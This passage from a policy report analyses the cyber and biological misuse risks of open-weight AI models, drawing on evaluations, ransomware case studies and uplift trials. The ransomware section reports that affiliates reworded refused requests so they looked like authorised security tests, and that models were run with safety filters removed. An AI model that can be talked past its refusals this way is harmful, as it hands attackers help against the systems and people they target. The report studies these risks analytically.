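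The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, may explain this weakness. If Kimi K3 learned partly from closed models, their refusals might have left it with fewer examples of cyberattacks than of ordinary programming. This explanation is unproven, but if it is correct, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

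On 14 August, three weeks after the Kimi K3 results, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which CAISI later judged the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai improved GLM-5.2's coding and its ability to work independently entirely through fine-tuning, without training a new model from scratch. A developer can therefore close much of the gap with closed models in one skill without paying for another full training run, so a measurement of the lag can go out of date within weeks.

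Four to five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Defenders found many flaws in that time, but the count of 10,000 does not measure how many were fixed or how many users installed the fixes. Firefox, whose developer had early access to Mythos Preview, still contained a serious unpublished flaw in October. Organisations outside Project Glasswing had to rely on its members to fix shared software, or use publicly available models that sometimes refused security work.

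By late October, finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty for many defenders. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures that strained emergency responders, although people dispute how much harm the spread of flaw-finding abilities has caused.

### What Z.ai's two weeks could achieve

Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's cyber skills. This was a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to selected users before the public. The first users were the security partners that Axios described.

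In two weeks, a partner can run the model on its own code, fix the most urgent flaws and learn what attacks built with the model look like. A company that controls its own servers could install the fixes immediately. Z.ai could also have stopped the release if the partners had found something alarming, but it could no longer do so once it had published the weights.

But most software updates reach users more slowly than that. If updates take a month to reach phones and three months to reach routers, as in the earlier example, a flaw a partner found on the first day would still be unpatched on most of those devices when the weights came out. Organisations that Z.ai did not select gained only what the partners shared with them. After the release, Z.ai no longer controlled who could use the model.

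The delay was also too short for much outside scrutiny. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights became public. A longer delay would have given governments time to test the model and warn the owners of exposed systems. But Z.ai would have lost some of its lead over rival open developers, and one of them could have released a similar model in the meantime.

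### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October 2026 and published its weights in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach Mythos 5's level. Its service launched about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed a month later. The institute concludes that the lag has stayed about the same since July, while open models have become more capable.

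One of the three networks followed basic security guidance. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that every machine on it ran real-time antivirus software and that its designers had disabled weaker ways of logging in. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither model finished the hardest network.

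Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but they show that an open model can sometimes defeat basic defences without human help. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and each success cost about $42. The institute tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot AI had released it, but had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 was no longer the best closed model by then, so the result shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with June's models rather than November's.

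### What a shorter lag costs defenders

A simple calculation shows why a few months matter. Suppose that a new closed model can attack a million systems, and that defenders start work at once and fix half of the remaining exposed systems every three months. The share still exposed when an open model catches up is:

Share exposed = 0.5^(months of lead ÷ 3)

With a seven-month lead, attackers using the open model can still reach about 20% of the systems, or 200,000. Shortening the lead to four months doubles that to about 40%, or 400,000. A two-week delay like Z.ai's would let defenders fix only about a tenth of the exposed systems, even if all defenders had access to the model.

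The effect depends on how fast defenders work:

| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

The extra three months help most in the middle row. Owners who update quickly are mostly safe either way, and most who update slowly are still exposed after seven months. For old routers and industrial equipment, faster repairs or replacement would help more than a modest delay in releasing weights.

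Defenders also need time to get access to the closed model and organise the work. If this takes two months, a seven-month lead leaves 31% of systems exposed instead of 20%, and a four-month lead leaves 63% instead of 40%. The useful lead runs from when defenders get access until attackers do, so a company that keeps a powerful model entirely to itself lengthens the measured lag without helping anyone outside prepare.

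The calculation treats the exposed systems as a fixed group, but each stronger model may find new flaws in systems that defenders have already repaired. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out less than three months after GLM-5.3's, so at the assumed pace defenders would not yet have fixed half of what GLM-5.3 could attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a closed model for security work that the company introduced on 5 November and offers to trusted defenders. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open model with similar skills will arrive between March and June 2027.

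## Which attackers gain, and what recorded attacks show

A capable open model helps some attackers more than others. It might let a beginner break into a computer for the first time, while an intelligence agency that already employs expert hackers might gain little except secrecy. In the best-documented attacks so far, criminals who already knew how to break into networks used AI to do familiar work faster. Investigators often cannot tell whether the attackers used an open-weight model.

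### How to describe an attacker

Zhang describes attackers by six attributes, each divided into levels. One of these, technical sophistication, means skill with AI and has five levels. People at the first level only type requests into existing services. Those at the second run a model on machines they control, and those at the third build automated tools around it. Experts, at the fourth, alter the weights, and pioneers, at the fifth, invent new methods. Knowledge of a field such as hacking or virology is a separate attribute, so a veteran hacker may know very little about AI.

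Attackers' budgets range from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and their time from less than a day to more than six months. Their organisation ranges from one to four people who do everything themselves to institutions of 100 or more, and their equipment from what anyone can buy or download to large permanent facilities. A single label such as "low-skilled" would hide many combinations of these attributes. Zhang gives the example of a small extremist cell with little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and time.

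Developers have described attackers much more loosely. Zhang compared the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026 and found that five did not describe a cyber attacker. Amazon wrote of "a moderately skilled actor" and Google DeepMind of "well-resourced state actors". The start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no such descriptions. Z.ai has since made some progress by co-writing a framework with Tse and colleagues, which asks developers to consider the source of a threat alongside the model's capabilities, the setting in which people use it and society's resilience.

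Zhang's attributes all measure what attackers can do. Intent and fear of detection also affect how much attackers gain from open weights. Many people could commit fraud with a model's help, but few want to. Those who do may worry that a closed provider will ban them or keep records that police can request. A ransomware criminal in a country that will not extradite may worry only about losing the account. A spy agency may worry more that a foreign company will see its targets.

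### What open weights add over a closed model

The table applies Zhang's levels to four familiar kinds of attacker. The pairings are only illustrative, because Zhang rates attributes rather than sorting attackers into fixed classes.

| Attacker | Likely resources | Main gain from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Types prompts; under $1,000; a few days | No refusals or bans, once someone else has modified the model |
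| Small criminal crew | Can run a model; up to $50,000; several weeks | Cheap repeated attempts, with no need for stolen accounts |
| Established ransomware group | Builds tools around models; separate roles; many months | Private, low-cost processing of stolen data |
| State agency | Can alter or train models; over $10 million; years | Secrecy from foreign companies, and models adapted to particular targets |

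Criminals can already buy some of these advantages. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon describes a trade in malicious chatbots, jailbreaks and stolen keys to closed models. Bass adds that someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can produce phishing emails and fraud scripts without buying any of these. About a week after Z.ai released the model in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass its safeguards.

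If OpenAI catches an attacker using ChatGPT, it will probably ban the account, but the attacker can look for another. A criminal who routinely buys stolen accounts would mainly save money and avoid interruptions by using open weights, which amplify what the criminal could already do. A beginner who does not know where to buy an account, or is afraid of getting caught, may gain more from open weights.

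Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that attackers can also fine-tune an open model for specific targets, and no provider will see them do it. States and the best-organised criminals gain most from this, because fine-tuning takes data and skill. In Zhang's scheme, someone who can fine-tune a model is at the second-highest level.

Attackers may not be able to use all these advantages. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware researchers had found in real use were not very good. He said attackers wanted to use AI to operate on a much larger scale, but most lacked the necessary skill. Baker spoke two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which is better at building exploits.

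### Do beginners or well-resourced groups gain most?

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has concentrated on non-state actors. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project to map how malicious actors could obtain AI capabilities and examine whether existing arms control and non-proliferation agreements could help. In November 2026 Lopez Conte warned that open-source AI was spreading among malicious non-state actors faster than policy was responding. This is a particular problem for arms control because criminal gangs will not sign the treaties that governments negotiate with one another.

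Tse and colleagues, by contrast, expect the risk from the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, who have the computing power and expertise to use them. But the cost of computing is a weaker barrier than it may seem. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $5 an hour per chip, the price used earlier for fine-tuning, an attacker could rent all eight for $40 an hour, $960 a day or about $29,000 a month. A day's use falls within Zhang's lowest band for money, and a month's use within the second lowest.

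For an established group, even the monthly cost is modest. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes a negotiation in which a ransomware group demanded $250,000 and received $190,000. That payment would cover more than six months of continuous rental.

An attacker can also pay a hosting company per request instead of renting chips, but then loses much of the privacy that makes open weights attractive.

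An attacker can run a small model without a hosting company. A model with 35 billion weights, compressed in the same way, takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on an expensive gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate suggests that such a model may be up to a year behind the best models, so a beginner at home would get weaker help.

Fine-tuning a very large model is harder than running it, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that one modified copy can spread to many users. Their argument therefore applies better to people who create modified models than to people who download them.

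Skill remains a barrier even when computing is cheap. A beginner may not know what to ask the model for, or may not notice when it has attacked the wrong machine. An expert team can do both but may already have good exploits. The largest gains may therefore go to small criminal crews that know how to use a stolen password and sell stolen data but cannot afford an exploit developer. Open models amplify the attacks these crews could already carry out and make some new kinds possible.

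### Five ransomware cases

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. Many ransomware groups develop the software and let outside criminals, called affiliates, use it for a share of the payments. Several affiliates have left evidence on exposed servers that they used AI.

| Attackers | AI model or tool | Open weights? | What they already had | New tactic? |
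|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Gentlemen's core members | Discussed Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and others | Yes, for several | An established ransomware business | No |
| Affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen | OpenCode with paid models | Unclear | Ransomware and stolen passwords | AI carried out steps that a person approved |
| Aurora operators | Cursor | Unclear from the tool | Passwords or an existing way in | AI helped with familiar work |
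| A Rhysida affiliate | OpenCode | Unclear from the tool | Ransomware and custom attack software | AI kept notes from one session to the next |
| A 3AM affiliate | Unknown | Unknown | Ransomware and common hacking tools | AI probably retried failed commands |

### The Gentlemen's interest in open models

The Gentlemen's leaked chats provide the strongest evidence that an established criminal group was interested in open-weight models. Someone offered the group's internal data for sale in May 2026 and published part of it. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) examines chats from November 2025 to April 2026, in which members discussed several Chinese models for programming and other technical tasks. One member recommended a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 with its refusals removed. Another suggested renting GPUs and using Qwen to search hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data for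 further ways into victims' systems.

The group probably would not have needed to rent computing power to run that copy of Qwen. Check Point Research reports that one member had a powerful computer for guessing passwords. Its graphics card, an RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for a compressed model of that size.

Open weights have clear advantages over a closed model for sorting stolen files. The task involves a huge amount of text, so paying a provider for each word could be expensive. Using a closed model would also mean sending a company the evidence of a crime. Criminals have always searched stolen files, but a model could make it worthwhile to search files that nobody would have had time to read.

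The chats do not show that anyone used an open model to break into a network. Members may have used some of these models through ordinary websites, since they discussed Z.ai's online chat service. KELA reports that the group's administrator used AI to build a control panel in three days but warned that someone still had to understand and correct the AI's output.

The Gentlemen were already capable without these models. According to Check Point Research, members had separate roles and a standard way of working. They entered networks through known flaws, guessed or stolen passwords, or access bought from other criminals, then stole data and encrypted the victim's systems. They also studied the leaked chats of Black Basta, an older ransomware group, and copied its methods.

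Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group's Rise* quotes a report that credits The Gentlemen's growth to a generous share for affiliates, a supply of stolen passwords, a rival's leaked methods, and "a few open-weight models with the safety filters removed". The first three would have helped the group without AI. The group claimed 483 victims in 66 countries in under a year, but nobody has shown how many of them resulted from its use of the models.

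KELA counted 3,349 ransomware victims that groups publicly claimed between 1 January and 13 May 2026, about 420 (14.5%) more than in the same period of 2025. The Gentlemen, a group that did not exist in early 2025, claimed 328 victims, equal to more than three-quarters of the increase. But the group let affiliates keep 90% of each ransom, and many of the affiliates it attracted would probably have worked for a rival otherwise. The Gentlemen therefore probably added far fewer than 328 attacks to the total, and the number due to open models was probably smaller still.

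### Attacks run through AI agents

In October 2026 the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers belonging to affiliates of two ransomware groups, The Gentlemen and INC. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes an organised system for AI-assisted break-ins. The affiliates targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). Their records contained 8,257 messages from 133 sessions with AI. Ahmed (2026) reports in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* that the servers also held stolen passwords and 46 versions of the encryption program.

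The affiliates used OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a language model act as an agent by running commands and reading the results. A person gave the agent instructions for each victim and reviewed every step. The affiliates accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. The Hacker News calls them commercial models, which could mean closed models or paid access to open ones.

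The affiliates did not need to run the model privately. They sent their requests through an outside service, and when a model refused, they reworded the request to make the attack look like an authorised security test. A modified open model would have spared them the rewording. They may have found the hosted models more capable or convenient, and may have thought it unlikely that anyone would stop them.

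The operators' methods were mostly familiar. Their records named seven known software flaws, three of which they had exploited in real attacks. Stolen passwords helped them more than sophisticated exploits did. In one case, a reused password gave them access to an organisation's remote access system, servers, backups and security tools. Their logs recorded mixed results against the security software that large companies use.

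Other ransomware criminals have used AI in similar ways. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) reports that the operators used Cursor, a commercial coding assistant, when they had already received passwords or an existing route into the victim's network.

IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes another exposed server, which the security company CloudSEK found. The agent searched for information, prepared tools and kept notes that let a new session continue the work. A human chose the targets and approved sensitive actions. The affiliate scanned hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for one software flaw without a confirmed success. The successful attacks relied on leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw in Metabase, a program for analysing data.

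The Rhysida affiliate also used OpenCode, software that anyone can download to connect a model to a computer. OpenCode works with both open-weight and closed models, so its use doesn't show which kind the affiliate used. If the model was closed, withholding open weights would not have prevented the attack.

It is unclear whether the leading ransomware groups use AI as eagerly as smaller ones. *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026), a blog post from 22 November, argues that newer and smaller crews were experimenting with automated attack tools while affiliates of Akira, Qilin and Rhysida were conspicuously absent. But *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026* (Takeda, 2026) had already found that Qilin appeared to use AI, and IntelFusions reported the Rhysida case a week after the blog post.

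These findings are partly compatible, because BushidoToken was writing about systems meant to automate an entire intrusion, while the Rhysida affiliate used a coding agent and supervised it closely. Affiliates also work independently, so one affiliate's methods are weak evidence about the rest of the group. Established criminals may have less reason to experiment when their current methods still earn money.

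### What Google has reported

Google has published stronger evidence that AI helps attackers do difficult technical work. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, describes the first time the company caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that has no available fix yet. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have stopped the attack in time.

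According to CyberInsider, a later Google report describes a criminal who built and launched a large password theft operation in under six hours. The attacker had compromised an organisation's cloud computers and used an AI coding chatbot with prepared instructions for several agents. Password theft is an old crime, so the main change was speed. If an attack takes hours instead of days to prepare, defenders have less time to notice it and warn others.

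By November 2026, Google had found that state-backed hackers and criminals were increasingly using systems in which several AI agents divide up the work. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one such system turned software flaws into working attacks by itself, and that attackers were using these systems to speed up long intrusions. BushidoToken lists Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the FBI among those that have recently reported criminals using such tools, including one called ARTEX.

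These reports strengthen the case for amplification and faster change, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of open weights. Tools like ARTEX supply the instructions and software around a model, so investigators who recognise the tool still have to establish which model it used and whether the attacker could have used another. If a closed model would have worked equally well, open release added little to that attack.

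### Why private use leaves little evidence

Providers of closed models base their reports partly on the misuse they see on their own servers. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Gemini, Google's main family of closed models, and on investigations of real break-ins. Developers of open models have no such record of what people do with copies they run privately.

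Suppose that 100 attackers use closed models and another 100 run open ones privately. Providers detect 30 of the first group, and exposed servers reveal three more from each group. The public record would then show 33 attackers using closed models and three using open ones, which would make closed models seem eleven times as common among attackers as open ones.

Evidence from victims' computers does not always show which model an attacker used. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack on a British school in September 2026. Investigators could not examine the attacker's computer, so they could not tell which model the attacker had used or whether it ran locally. They also could not rule out that a person had copied commands back and forth between the model and the school's network.

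The investigators' evidence that the attacker used AI came mainly from timing. Over nine retries, the attacker took 40 to 101 seconds to send a new version of a failed command, whether the change was small or large. Moving on to a new task took several minutes. A person would normally need longer to rewrite a whole command than to correct one detail, so the investigators concluded that a human was probably choosing the tasks and a model was handling the retries. They found nothing new among the attacker's tools.

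Evidence from exposed servers has its own bias, because careful criminals do not leave their servers open. BushidoToken reports that the small WhiteArmor group ran ARTEX from the same server as its original public website. Skilled groups may use AI without making such mistakes, so they may be underrepresented in the record.

AI agents can also make attacks easier to study. Investigators learned in unusual detail how the attackers worked from the Rhysida affiliate's notes and the thousands of saved messages in the INC case. A criminal who worked by hand might have left much less evidence. The record may therefore overstate AI's share of all attacks. It may also understate the share of AI-assisted attacks that used open weights.

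### Black October

In early October 2026, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert argued that open models with strong cyber skills had not dramatically changed the threat, though others disagreed. GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month, and Lambert saw little evidence of unusual harm. Lambert wrote that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", because the release would have accelerated existing attack trends rather than caused a step change.

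This was a response to much more alarming predictions. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos Preview. Anthropic had warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers with the model to find unknown flaws in essentially all software, causing chaos.

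A wave of serious flaws that people called Black October followed. Two were in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, and could let an attacker take control of the computer running a site. One had been in the code for 14 years. Someone had noticed it in 2024 but did not consider it important, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Several teams found the PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, so Black October does not show that open weights caused the crisis. It does show that people can use a closed model to find dangerous flaws in old software, which defenders then have to repair under great pressure.

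Dan Lorenc, whose team helped test the fixes, heard that a PHP flaw would soon be announced and used a leading model to find it that night. Attackers may have been as quick. Amazon reported that they were exploiting a PHP flaw by 17 October, four days before the planned announcement, though it is unclear how they found it or whether they used AI.

The PHP developers planned to publish the fixes on 21 October, but news of them got out more than six hours early. Several sites went offline or stopped accepting posts while they waited for the update. The Internet Archive also went offline briefly after seeing attacks. Its staff used Anthropic's Claude to adapt the fixes to older versions of PHP, and used models running on their own machines to simulate attacks and test the fixes.

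This emergency supports parts of both arguments. Mowshowitz compares it to the Y2K computer problem, which caused little damage because people worked hard to fix it beforehand. Defenders' exhausting work may likewise have prevented a disaster here. But the Internet Archive's experience fits Lambert's view that open models can help defenders as well as attackers.

On 30 October Lambert partly revised the earlier argument, conceding that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult period in which the software industry has to change how it works. Lambert still mostly stood by the prediction, though with some nervousness. Technology companies were clearly having to work much harder, but Lambert did not see public infrastructure failing.

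A weakness of Lambert's original comparison is that some defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for about four months when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August. Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 therefore faced better-prepared targets than attackers with Mythos Preview would have in April. A quiet month after GLM-5.3's release does not show that an open release four months earlier would have been equally harmless.

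A month is also a short time to look for harm. Criminals have to learn what a new model can do, build tools around it and find victims, and victims may not report an attack for weeks. Lambert points out that even an exploit like the one Epoch AI built for Firefox is only one step in an attack.

The most alarming predictions rarely include a date or a level of harm that would count as a disaster. The 14.5% rise in claimed ransomware victims in early 2026 is a rough baseline, because it came before GLM-5.3. A 30% rise a year later would look like acceleration, while a tripling of claimed victims would be much harder to reconcile with Lambert's view. Even a tripling would not show how much open weights had contributed, because attackers can use closed models too, and victims who pay quickly may never appear in the count.

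## Biological misuse and the role of expertise

Biological attacks are so rare that researchers cannot track trends in them, as they can with imperfect counts of ransomware victims. But a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Few people have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one. Wider access to models therefore matters more here than for other kinds of misuse, because a model could give the skill to someone who already wants to use it.

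Suppose, using invented figures, that one adult in a million wants to cause mass death and that 100,000 people have the necessary skill. If the wish is equally common among skilled and unskilled people, there is about a 10% chance that at least one person has both. If a model gave the skill to 10 million people, about ten of them would also want to cause mass death. Making the original 100,000 people twice as productive would leave the 10% chance unchanged.

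### What an attacker needs

An attacker needs written knowledge, hands-on skill, materials and intent. A model can help with some of these much more than others.

| Requirement | What it includes | What a model could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | Facts, plans and instructions | Much of it, with explanations and corrections |
| Hands-on skill | Doing laboratory work reliably and noticing mistakes | Coaching, but not practice |
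| Materials | Equipment, supplies and a place to work | Advice at most |
| Intent | The wish to cause harm | Nothing directly, though a private copy removes the fear that a company is watching |

Much hands-on skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually learned through practice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They also argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. That claim would be hard to settle in public because a convincing demonstration would itself be dangerous.

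How much a model helps also depends on what its user can already do. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Lone attackers must still do all the physical work, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment. States may gain least in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter to a programme that already has specialists and laboratories. Models may therefore extend the ability to misuse biology mainly to people who already have part of the necessary expertise.

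### Early studies and the missing comparison

A 2023 classroom exercise at MIT first drew attention to the question. Within an hour, chatbots had helped people without scientific training identify possible pandemic pathogens and had suggested ways to obtain them. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exercise had no control group. The same people might have found the same information with a search engine. The exercise showed what chatbots would tell beginners but not how much the chatbots helped them, and readers could easily confuse the two.

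Later studies added a group with internet access only, and the effect mostly disappeared. OpenAI tested 100 people, half experts and half students. Chan and colleagues report that access to GPT-4 improved their accuracy at most mildly, and not by a statistically significant amount. The research organisation RAND compared attack plans from 15 teams and found no significant difference in how workable they were (p = 0.64). These studies were too small to rule out a modest effect, and they used models from 2023.

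### Novices at a computer

More recent models help novices much more with biology problems on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tests. Ten had no science background and alternated between using AI models and using the internet alone. The other 47 had science backgrounds, could program, and typically did one task under one of the two conditions.

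Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their statistically adjusted accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% without models. They beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help available.

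The novices gained nothing from models on one long virology task, where the group with models scored 53% and the internet group scored 58%. Everyone had received the scientific paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed the models' advantage in finding information. This result is weaker evidence than the others because some participants missed part of the instructions and models sometimes refused to help. But if their explanation is right, models help people less when they already have the right document.

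Writing a good plan may be harder than answering separate questions. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, reported a study in which non-experts working alone planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only public tools such as a search engine, a second had a model from the start, and a third planned without a model and then revised with one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group each came from.

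The study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological plans. It did not confirm one for biological plans, even though experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as a PhD-level teacher's. One bad step can make a whole plan fail, so correct answers to many separate questions may not be enough.

UK AISI has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute checked the plans in a laboratory, which gives better evidence than expert opinion. But someone who can write a workable plan may still be unable to carry it out.

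Experts may benefit from planning help too. In 2026 Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 on a planning exercise when they used a model and 0.37 when they used only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest published laboratory trial found much less benefit than the computer tests did. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading closed models of mid-2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to complete five tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus. They received safety training, a short course on using AI and a fully equipped laboratory, but no scientific instruction. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

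| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Kept cells growing successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Success on a typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

So few people completed the core tasks that the first row is weak evidence about whether models help. The data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

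The last row combines the results from all the tasks, using a method the researchers chose after seeing the data. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for these models and users. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. Some of them might have finished more tasks with more time.

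Forecasters had expected a much larger effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both groups did worse than that, so people who know the field well underestimated how hard the work would be for novices.

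Participants in the trial did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project, as a real attacker would. According to Transformer, UK AISI says its internal studies found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This may be consistent with Hong and colleagues' trial, where some novices succeeded with AI and some without it. The important question is how many more novices succeed because of the model.

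### Why good answers did not lead to finished work

Models were already outperforming experts on written tests when the trial began. Chan and colleagues report that on a test of fixing problems in virology experiments, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But experts write such tests in precise technical language, and a novice using a model has to describe the problem, decide what to ask next and notice when the answer is wrong.

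Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Missing hands-on skill was only part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed one task using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The others had often failed to do so because a model gave them bad advice. The original analysis had made the physical work look like the main obstacle, because 56 people in the group seemed to have chosen the right materials and only 12 of them then completed the task.

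Of the 29 people who used the right inputs, 12 (41%) succeeded. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 people who started the task would have succeeded if all of them had used the right inputs. That figure is probably too high, because the people who chose the right inputs may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But better advice could plausibly have produced more successes without improving anyone's laboratory skills. The physical work still mattered, since 17 of the 29 failed even with the right inputs.

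Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. Test scores alone are a weaker measure of this progress than they used to be. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology test questions no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were mostly on the difficult questions that researchers think are most relevant to real risks. A trial with current models could therefore find a larger effect, though nobody can work out its size from test scores.

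Automation could reduce the need for hands-on skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. Its users need less practical expertise, but other people had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and fix some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. For now, an attacker would need access to such a laboratory as well as a model.

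### What current open-weight models add

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, according to The Next Web. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so GLM-5.2 is probably better at biology than the mid-2025 models in the laboratory trial. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of SaferAI's biology tasks. These results show that help with biology is easy to get from the model, but not that a novice could use it to finish dangerous work.

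The laboratory trial is still relevant to open models because its participants used closed models without their safety filters, which put them in much the same position as someone who downloads an open model. But the trial's results provide little reassurance about a model that is a year newer.

The marginal risk of an open release depends on how well closed models block the same help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. If closed models help novices that readily, an equally capable open model adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to develop weapons. As such safeguards improve, closed models give less of this help, so a new open model can add more risk than one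 released a year earlier, even if it is no better at biology.

### Biological design models

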